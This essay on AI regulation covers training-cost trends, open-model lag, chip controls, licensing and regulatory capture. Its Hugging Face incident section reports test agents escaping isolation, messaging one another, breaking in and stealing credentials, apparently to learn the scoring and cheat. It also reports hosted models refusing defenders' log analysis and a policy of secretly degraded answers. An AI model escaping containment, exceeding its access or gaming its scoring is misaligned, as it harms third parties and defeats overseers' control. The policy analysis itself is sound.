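Narayanan and Kapoor built their 2023 case against licensing on this second trend. If the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor g every year, then after t years it has fallen from C0 to C0/g^t. The time it takes to reach some lower cost C1 is therefore

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(g)

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* cites as evidence a 44-fold fall in the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard between 2012 and 2019. The cost fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At this rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after 8.5 years.

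They probably understated their case, because the figure of 44 seems to leave out the falling price of chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that better algorithms alone cut the operations needed for this task by 97.7% over the same period, which is a factor of about 43. The computing power that a dollar buys in machine learning chips has also grown about 1.4 times each year. Including that growth shortens the wait to a little over five years.

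Language models have improved faster. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate by Anson Ho and others that better algorithms make a given amount of compute 2.8 times as useful each year. Rounding that to 3 gives a wait of 4.2 years, or closer to 3.5 if chips also get cheaper.

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
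|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | Image classifiers, 2012–2019, algorithms only | 8.5 |
| 2.4x | The same, with cheaper chips | 5.3 |
| 3x | Language models, algorithms only, rounded up | 4.2 |
| 3.9x | Language models at 2.8x, with cheaper chips | 3.4 |
| 6x | An assumed faster rate | 2.6 |

The sixfold rate is a stress test, and no measurement of training costs described here is that high. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. They also cite Mosaic's 2022 claim to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 price, which is about 3.2-fold a year. The price of running a finished model has fallen much faster, at least ninefold a year by the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use, but that rate doesn't belong in a calculation about training.

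All these rates describe the past, and developers outside the best laboratories may not benefit fully from the improvements. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. If the best laboratories keep their improvements secret, costs fall more slowly for everyone else. Techniques for spreading a training run over several data centres could make large runs harder to identify, though Sastry and colleagues expect such runs to remain enormously expensive.

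With algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year, a regulator that wants to keep covering every model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP today would have to lower the threshold to about 6 × 10^22 within five years. A run of that size costs about $80,000 at today's rental prices, so the rule would cover university departments and small companies worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor predict ever harsher enforcement for this reason, and on these numbers they are right about a regulator with that aim.

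### Whether the leaders stay ahead

A regulator could choose to control only the most advanced models at any given time. Pilz and colleagues explain why this might work. Greater efficiency lets more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect), but it also gives everyone more performance for the same money (the performance effect). By the time $1 million buys what $100 million used to, a company that still spends $100 million can train a much better model. The companies with the biggest budgets have also been raising them. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

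On this view, new dangers usually appear first at a handful of companies. A government that oversees those companies sees each danger before it spreads, even though it can't stop the spread. Pilz and colleagues claim only that such oversight would address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

Gundlach and colleagues think the leaders' advantage will shrink even if their budgets keep growing. They start from a scaling law, an equation fitted to earlier training runs. It relates compute, C, to a model's loss, L, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text:

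L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor. The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what remains, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less.

They then imagine two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on a training run, enough for about 10^20 FLOP (C0). The "meek" developer spends the same amount every year. The leader increases its spending by a factor of 3.57 a year (g_i). Both benefit equally from better chips (g_h = 1.4) and better algorithms (g_alg = 2.8). After t years, the difference between their losses is

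1070 × [(g_alg × g_h)^t × C0]^(−0.155) − 1070 × [(g_alg × g_h × g_i)^t × C0]^(−0.155)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the time at which the leader's advantage peaks:

t = ln[ln(g_alg × g_h × g_i) / ln(g_alg × g_h)] / (0.155 × ln(g_i))

With their numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years it has fallen to about 0.09, even though the leader is by then spending about $336 million on a run and the meek developer still only $1,000. Both are approaching the same floor, so the leader has little left to gain. The date of the peak is sensitive to the scaling law, and an older version with an exponent of 0.057 puts it at about ten years.

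The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best commercial models overall with the best ones costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens to run, and found that the cheaper models had caught up remarkably. But this comparison used the price of running a model, not the compute needed to train it. When they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing.

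Their argument depends most on the assumption that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. They acknowledge that it may not hold for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Developers now rely heavily on both methods, so the equation may describe the models of 2023 better than those of 2026. A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. Very little text contains arithmetic, for example, so being unable to add barely raises a model's average loss.

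Long tasks magnify small differences too. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right, another gets 95%, and neither can correct its mistakes. The better model completes a fifty-step job about 60% of the time, and the weaker one about 8%. Gundlach and colleagues also find, in their own model, that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task has more steps. Contests between models could prolong that advantage as well, since a trader or a hacker only has to be slightly better than the opponent.

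The value of the leaders' advantage to a regulator depends on the danger. In software, defenders with a better model can find and repair weaknesses before attackers with a worse one discover them. In biology, a better model may be little help. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. The danger there depends on when weaker models become good enough to design such a toxin, and a limit on compute can only postpone that date.

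### How far behind open models are

The cost formula applies to people who train their own models, but most people would find it easier to wait for a developer with a large budget to publish a good enough model, then download it. Researchers have measured how long that wait is.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was no better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. This test was generous to open models, because it counted one as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the comparison. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

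The capability gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch warns that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, finds that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months. AISI tested only the ability to attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, China's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about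 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders, so real targets would be harder.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The cyber gap it measured therefore narrowed, while the general gap Epoch measured widened slightly. These findings don't conflict, because they cover different abilities and periods. AISI adds that its result doesn't show whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

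Newer comparisons are less systematic. Using data from June 17, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, level with a closed model released 3.4 months before it. But the best closed model by then scored 60. When the best closed models have just improved sharply, an open model can be only a few months behind and still score much lower. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich, whereas they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025, for anything of economic value.

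These measurements explain why Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of the time gained shrank from years in 2023 to months in 2026. An estimate of years is about right if everyone has to wait for training to become cheap, but the gain shrinks to months if a well-funded company gives its model away. An American licence that kept a new capability out of American open models would therefore gain perhaps four to seven months, unless Chinese developers were also restrained in some way. The measured lag can't show how long the wait would be if those developers had fewer chips.

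### The record of chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites DeepSeek's R1 as proof that such controls cannot by themselves prevent highly capable models from emerging. That is right, and the Chinese models released since R1 are stronger evidence for it. But the controls can still slow the development of such models.

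There are signs that the limits have held. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Chinese training runs also appear to be smaller. Epoch's estimates for leading Chinese open models of late 2025 and early 2026 are mostly between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and ChinaTalk put the largest Chinese runs at about 2 × 10^25 in October. Epoch estimates 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, though both figures are speculative. Chinese companies appear to have much less compute and to get more out of it, partly through better engineering and partly, if the American accusations are true, through distillation.

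Smuggling has made up some of the shortage. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. If each chip cost $30,000, that is a little over 5,000 chips. At the training efficiency assumed earlier, they could perform 10^25 operations in about two months. That is enough hardware for one laboratory to do a training run larger than most of China's, though it would barely have changed the national total, and nobody knows how many other smuggling rings there are.

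The compute figures support Amodei's claim that the controls still hold China back, although he has an interest in the claim because his company competes with Chinese laboratories. One of Reuters' sources expects the November chip rule to delay Moonshot, which also supports the claim. A run of 10^25 operations would take roughly a year on about 750 H100s, the rule's threshold.

A country four months behind can't dominate the frontier, but it can still publish a model that helps criminals four months after an American company first builds one. Chip controls therefore do more to prevent the authoritarian military superiority Amodei fears than to prevent misuse by small groups, who can use whatever Chinese developers publish.

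No one can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, so critics can cite the short lag as proof that the controls failed, and supporters can reply that there would otherwise be no lag at all. Chinese companies' efforts to get American chips suggest that the shortage hurts. The controls may undermine themselves over time. Sastry and colleagues warn that the controls give China a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. They think this would be extremely difficult, but if China succeeded, the United States would lose the influence over chips that makes the controls possible.

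### Controls inside the chip

Gomes argues that restricting open models may make the world less safe. If people can't get a model legally, he expects them to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and informal copies, which nobody monitors. He also thinks the restrictions would mostly burden poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so for many governments an open model is the only kind they can run and adapt themselves.

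Gomes's evidence for displacement is weaker than his evidence for inequality. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people disobey their employers, but not that a legal restriction would drive so much activity out of sight that the total risk would rise. Gomes also accepts that more activity would stay visible if a government combined restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, so his objection is to restricting models without offering an alternative.

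He would rather let open models circulate and put the safeguards in the hardware. A chip could keep a secure record of its work, give inspectors proof that the record is genuine, and limit large jobs that lack such proof. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Publishing weights would remain legal, which meets one of the critics' main demands. But monitoring chip owners through their hardware is more intrusive than requiring a few large companies to report when they cross a computing threshold, and people who fear surveillance may well prefer the threshold.

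The proposal also doesn't deal well with smaller models, which Gomes stresses now run on ordinary consumer hardware. Safeguards placed only in data-centre chips, as Sastry and colleagues would want, can't affect those models, while putting safeguards in every laptop would create the universal monitoring that Howard warned about.

Much of the technology doesn't exist yet. In the hardware paper, Ansari rates twenty mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long, and electricity meters can reveal a large data centre. There is no working prototype of a chip that securely counts its own operations. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least developed. Ansari thinks they wouldn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors could detect tampering.

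Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and another four years to get it into enough machines. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, they would finish between late 2031 and 2034. If the cost of training falls by two-thirds each year until then, a run that costs $100 million now will cost less than $250,000 before such chips are common. The chips could help a regulator oversee the largest training runs of the 2030s, but they would arrive too late to control who can train a model like today's best.

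## Whether regulators can know enough in advance

Even a regulator that could count every chip would have to decide which models are dangerous and what their developers should do about the danger. Critics of AI regulation often argue that nobody knows enough to decide this in advance. Their main arguments are older than today's AI, and they are much stronger against some kinds of rules than others.

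### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against letting one authority plan a whole economy. Much of the knowledge a planner would need is about particular circumstances, and only the people on the spot have it. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. A central office can't collect such facts in time. It would also have to turn them into statistics, which lump unlike things together and lose the details that matter. Prices convey some of this information without a planner. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why.

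Hayek's argument is strong against any attempt to decide centrally what people should use AI for. A nurse who discovers that a model writes good discharge letters knows something that officials in a ministry don't. The argument is weaker against safety tests. Hayek concedes that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, though he adds that somebody still has to choose them. Whether a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus is largely a scientific question, and a few specialists and the company that built the model are best placed to answer it. Prices are little help here, because although a manufacturer pays for the tin it uses, a company whose model damages a stranger's computers may pay nothing unless the law makes it liable.

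### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't tell what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around it, which makes it harder to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that people with an interest in the technology then obstruct control. *Collingridge dilemma*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes his summary of the early stage, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

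Kimi K3 went through both stages in a few days. The Chinese government could have stopped the release of the model's weights only while officials still had to guess how people would use them.

Critics of regulation cite early ignorance as a reason to wait, but the difficulty of late control is an equally good reason to act early. The dilemma shows that a government will make mistakes whenever it acts, but not which mistakes are worse. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to undo. By that standard, publishing the weights of a possibly dangerous model is a bad decision, because nobody can undo it. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule, although companies that profit from the rule may fight to keep it. This part of his thinking deserves more attention. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found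 that researchers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma often but engage with his work less deeply than those citations suggest.

### The pacing problem

Technology often changes faster than laws do, which writers on regulation call the pacing problem. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that governments should therefore let people try new technologies without asking first, unless opponents make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Otherwise, he argued, competition, the courts and existing laws can deal with problems as they appear.

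Thierer's rule has an exception for serious harm, so it doesn't settle the dispute over the most capable models, which is mostly about whether the case for serious harm is compelling yet. His approach works well when the first harms are small and repairable, such as bad tax advice from a chatbot, but badly when the first harm could be a pandemic. The pacing problem is also much worse for some laws than for others. A statute that names a technique or a number can be out of date within a year or two, while courts have applied the general duty to take reasonable care to one new technology after another.

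The European Union's AI Act looks like a clear example of the problem. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The act came into force in August 2024.

Then the EU postponed some of the act's main duties. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also moved the date for AI inside regulated products, such as toys and lifts, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

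The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mostly for administrative reasons. The European standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline for turning the act's general requirements into technical specifications. Without these, companies would have had to comply without detailed guidance on what the act required. Some member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to cut the cost of compliance, and European companies had lobbied for a pause.

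None of these reasons is that AI had outgrown the rules. Using software to sort job applicants raises much the same questions as it did in 2021, and the standards bodies were late with work assigned to them in 2023. A critic can fairly answer that the delay still shows government is too slow, whatever the cause. But the postponed rules cover uses of AI, and critics of licensing usually prefer such rules to rules on models. The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, although the code of practice explaining them was about two months late.

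### Howard's case for regulating uses

Howard argues that a language model, like a computer or a pen, can serve almost any purpose, so its maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He says the only way to come close is to keep the model itself away from people and let them use it through a restricted service, which he rejects because it would concentrate power in a few companies. He also argues that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity", because a model is only a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others and can't hurt anyone until someone uses it. He would therefore leave development alone and regulate what people do with the finished model, especially in high-risk settings such as medicine.

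Howard is right that no developer can guarantee a model's safety, but regulators rarely ask for a guarantee. A carmaker can't promise that nobody will drive into a crowd, and the law still requires working brakes. Requiring developers to find out how much a model helps a poisoner could do some good even if poisoners sometimes succeeded. Howard's position is also milder than his premise. In a footnote he says developers should still consider ethics and impact, and he accepts that toolmakers may be liable if negligent. He denies only that anyone needs to ensure safety at the point of development.

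Howard also believed in 2023 that there was time to wait. He cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. His case for waiting therefore depended on a prediction, as does the case for early regulation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and it had reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face without any human telling them to. They obtained passwords and other credentials, along with a limited amount of private data.

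OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the attack, including two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat, often because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI had first said that the models were after the answers to the test.

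An unreleased internal research prototype was mainly responsible for the harm. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first statement on the incident that it had never intended to release this model to the public. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, was also involved, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributed only roughly 5% of the activity to it.

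Howard could reply that testing a model counts as using it. He defines development as training a model, and use as making the model part of a system. OpenAI had connected these models to servers and asked them to attack software, which seems to fit his definition of use. But then much of what developers do on their own premises is also use, and regulating use would no longer leave developers alone. The distinction is also weaker than in 2023, because developers now train models partly by having them carry out tasks on computers, so training can be harmful even though a stored file of weights is not. OpenAI reports that during training runs in May, agents found ways to message one another and reach the internet without permission.

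The incident is awkward for supporters of licensing too. The harm came from the kind of test a licensing authority might demand. A permit required only before release wouldn't have covered the model, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it. A permit required before training would have covered it, but would have helped only if its conditions included better isolation or closer monitoring.

A regulator might not have known about the attack on Hugging Face in advance, since OpenAI itself didn't put the evidence together in time. One of its teams noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The managers who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company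 missed or failed to act on. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

An outside regulator would therefore almost certainly not have predicted the attack. But OpenAI's records contained evidence of a problem for weeks, and the company had the means to recognise it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. The company did not know about the problem because its monitoring and internal communication were poor, and a rule can address both.

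### The defence

Hugging Face's own response gives the critics better evidence. Its security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with closed models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model locally kept the stolen credentials from going to anyone else. Fortune (2026) reported that this choice of model attracted even more attention than the attack.

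Hayek's argument applies well here, because the security team knew that it was the victim, but a provider that received only attack code couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that the defenders had less access to capable tools than the attacking side, because OpenAI had reduced its own restrictions. If the US government had already forbidden American companies to run Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had to find another model in the middle of an attack.

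Still, this was one incident at a company whose business depends on open models, and the obstacle was a commercial policy that the providers can change. Hugging Face called the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers can check defenders' identities before an emergency and then relax the safeguards for them. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to such a programme. Mishcon de Reya also favours different levels of access, with real accountability for those who get more. But a small company that has never thought about an attack may not have applied for such access, so a model that anyone can download would still be useful to it.

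### Who bears the cost of rules on uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulating uses of AI can burden far more people than regulating models. They wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment before Ball joined the White House. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025 and whose basic approach appeared in at least a dozen other states. It would have required businesses to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment whenever they used AI for a decision that could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance and healthcare.

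The problem was that the bill defined "decision" broadly enough to include small choices made on the way to a larger one. If an employer advertises a job on social media, an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the employer might have to assess its use of social media. Asking a chatbot to help write the job description might count as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, although they say the bill exempted users that counted as small businesses. A larger employer would face the same problem.

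They put the number of American firms developing frontier models at five to ten, while a rule on uses can reach every large bank, insurer and hospital. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict rule costs each of ten developers $10 million a year, and a mild one costs each of 50,000 businesses $10,000. The mild rule could then cost $500 million a year in total, and the strict one only $100 million. Less visibly, a rule on uses would lead senior managers worried about legal risk to take over decisions about AI from staff who might have found good uses for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite research by Jeffrey Ding, who finds that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology come largely from its spread through many workplaces. Hayek's argument is therefore a strong objection to a broad rule on uses, perhaps stronger than it is to a safety test for a few developers.

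HB 1709 is unusually easy to criticize. A law that covered only the final decision on a loan or an insurance claim would avoid most of these absurdities, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law could be reasonable. Their other objection, which applies even to a well-drafted rule, is that regulating the businesses that use a model makes the wrong people responsible for finding problems that arise in training. If training has left a model inclined to deceive people, those businesses usually can't detect this, and some of them may be its victims.

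### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want to rely on rules about models either. They point to the weaknesses of compute thresholds and the difficulty of defining a model. A law that requires a report on every new model has to define when an altered model counts as new, and developers constantly retrain, combine and extend their models. They would have to file reports constantly if every small change counted, but a dangerous change could go unreported if only large ones did.

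They propose regulating the company instead. The law might cover, for example, any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They compare this with American financial regulation, which supervises banks because a badly managed bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Regulators can approve a drug itself because what its maker does after it leaves the factory doesn't usually make it more dangerous. AI developers are more like banks, as OpenAI's failure to pass on its own team's warning shows.

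The lightest version would require only disclosure. A company would regularly report any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or selling, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a risk of severe harm. This duty would have covered OpenAI's prototype, which a rule about released models would have missed. Disclosure also helps with Collingridge's dilemma, since it informs a government while control is still fairly easy, without committing it to further action. Even Howard supports some compulsory disclosure, for example of how developers built a model.

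However, a company can only disclose what it knows. In early July, OpenAI's managers could honestly have left the agents' messages out of a report because they didn't understand what the messages meant. The law would therefore have to require monitoring as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if duties begin only when a company discovers a dangerous property, the company has a reason not to look.

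Outside investigators can find what a company has overlooked, but they depend on its goodwill if no law lets them in. OpenAI decided which dates METR's investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions and says the redactions removed nothing important to them, except where it noted otherwise. It also admits that some of its judgement calls were affected by not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting investigators. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

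Legislators can also plan for their own mistakes by setting dates for revising a law. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, required the Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses. California's 2025 law requires a state department to recommend updates to its main definitions each year, starting by January 2027. Scheduled revision would keep a list or a number from going badly out of date, but it wouldn't have prevented the European delay, which came from unfinished standards rather than from the list. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulators would have the expertise to keep updating technical thresholds well. They expect a limit based on spending to need fewer changes, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

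A company might try to escape such a limit by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Bank regulators already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, and AI regulators could easily spot an attempt because there are so few firms at the frontier. Dangerous abilities that spread to developers below the limit or outside the country are much harder to deal with. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, a law covering the biggest American companies gives early warning of a danger but doesn't prevent its spread.

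Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. They write that strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work for long without close cooperation between governments. They favour heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. Because they expect the best defences to rely on frontier models, they think the companies that build those models would still need supervision.

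## Whether government control concentrates power

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose supervising the few companies that build the best models. Licensing would also let the government decide which companies those are. Many critics think licensing would give a small group of firms and officials more power than anyone should have, and some consider that a greater danger than the misuse it is meant to prevent. Companies might use the rules to keep out competitors and governments might use them against people they dislike, two dangers that have different remedies.

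### Howard's argument

Howard made the case in 2023 in response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing as a way to enforce them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who has a powerful model's weights can do far more with it than someone who reaches it through a restricted service.
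2. Licensing leaves the weights with a few companies and lets a few officials choose the companies.
3. Those who have the best models use them to build better ones, so their lead grows.
4. People left outside will steal the weights, pay for a training run of their own, or manoeuvre themselves into the companies and government departments in charge.
5. Licensing therefore produces an extreme imbalance of power and a fight over it, which could do the kind of damage it was meant to prevent.

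Howard's argument is meant for a world in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls instead, he expects that licensing would be unnecessary and might let some firms capture a valuable market, which would be a shame but one "we can live with". His argument is therefore strongest in the world where publishing a model's weights would be most dangerous.

### The premises in 2026

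Full access has proved very valuable. Hugging Face's security team had to switch to an open model in July because commercial services refused to analyse an attack on the company. A milder case appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners found a fix.

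Customers may not know when a provider has made their service worse. Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic had a policy under which Claude could give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing models, without telling them. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected.

However, Howard compares people who have the best model's weights with people who have only a service. Most outsiders can now also use an open model that is a few months behind the best closed ones, and can study and retrain it as they like. Their disadvantage is much smaller than he feared, but only because developers keep publishing such models. Howard points out that a strict licence could stop them. Even if an open model were trained exactly like an approved closed one, its developer couldn't guarantee what strangers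 would do with their copies. If the licence required that guarantee, no open model could be licensed.

The premise that licensing leaves the best models with a few companies is harder to test, because the United States has no such licence and a few companies already have the best models. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and says universities can barely get access to systems built on their own research. Howard himself lists reasons for concentration that have nothing to do with licensing. Google, for example, has more data than its rivals, designs its own chips and learns from the people who use its products. A licence would add to this concentration and might make it harder to reverse. That is a serious objection, but a more modest one than the claim that control creates the imbalance.

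There is little sign that the leaders' advantage is growing quickly. If better models made their owners improve much faster than everyone else, the gap between open and closed models should be widening quickly, but the measured gap is still only a few months. The comparisons may miss some of the effect because they leave out models that laboratories keep to themselves, such as the OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Distillation also weakens Howard's premise, because a competitor can use it to improve its own model with access only to the restricted service.

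Howard was right that outsiders would go to great lengths to get advanced AI. Chinese companies have allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips. His prediction that outsiders could pay for their own models now looks weaker. He thought a model would cost about $100 million, which any company with $7 billion in annual revenue could afford. If a frontier model costs $2 billion instead, the share of that revenue needed rises from 1.4% to 29%.

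All this happened without a licensing law. A closed model is worth stealing because it is better than what people can get legally, and licensing would make theft more tempting mainly by removing legal alternatives. If theft is as easy as Howard believes, the result is also less of an oligarchy than he suggests, because his "haves" include organised crime and everyone who downloads stolen weights from hidden websites, which could be a lot of people. People who obey the law would lose out, which is unfair and possibly dangerous, but power would not be confined to a handful of companies.

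One of the white paper's lead authors has since replied to Howard that the paper acknowledged each of his main points, and that several of its authors had already written about the danger of too much centralised power. The lead author concedes that the paper should have said more. The reply is a good answer to the charge that supporters of licensing never thought about power. But it doesn't show that they gave the danger enough weight, since the paper acknowledged it only briefly.

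The same author recalls that in July 2023 the paper's authors asked Howard whether he would still want to publish an AI system if it turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than the right to vote. By this account, he replied that AI is not like an atomic bomb. This reply avoids the question, since nobody knows what future systems will be like and policymakers have to allow for being wrong. Supporters of licensing face an equally awkward question about what happens when someone they distrust runs the licensing board.

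### How companies capture their regulators

Economists have long suspected that regulation serves the companies it regulates. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants and shapes it for its own benefit. A government can fix prices or keep out new competitors, which greatly benefits a few companies and costs each member of the public very little. Suppose a rule transfers $1 billion a year from 330 million Americans to five companies. Each company gains $200 million, which gives it good reason to hire lobbyists, while each American loses about $3 and may never hear of the rule.

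One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which routes each American airline could fly. He noted that it had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. The capture was reversible, but Congress did not begin dismantling this system until 1978, forty years after the board was created.

The airline case also suggests how to design a less harmful licence. A new airline had to convince the board that the public needed its service, so existing airlines could argue that it didn't. Congress abolished that test but kept the separate rules on aircraft safety. An AI licence that anyone could get by passing published tests would be closer to those safety rules. It could still favour big companies because testing is expensive, and even in aviation, Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. But it would give officials much less room to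 protect companies they like.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why bad rules often have respectable supporters. Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays suited both Baptists, who argued that drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who made money when the legal shops closed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect them from startups and open-source competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win, and cited the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest banks grew even bigger.

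Some of those banks grew by buying failing rivals during the crisis, before the reforms, which weakens the banking example. More importantly, Yandle's story could be true whether or not the Baptists are right. A company may profit from a rule that also prevents disasters, just as makers of smoke alarms profit from fire codes. The theory is a good reason to examine the details of a rule that large companies support, such as who pays for it and who decides whether a competitor has complied.

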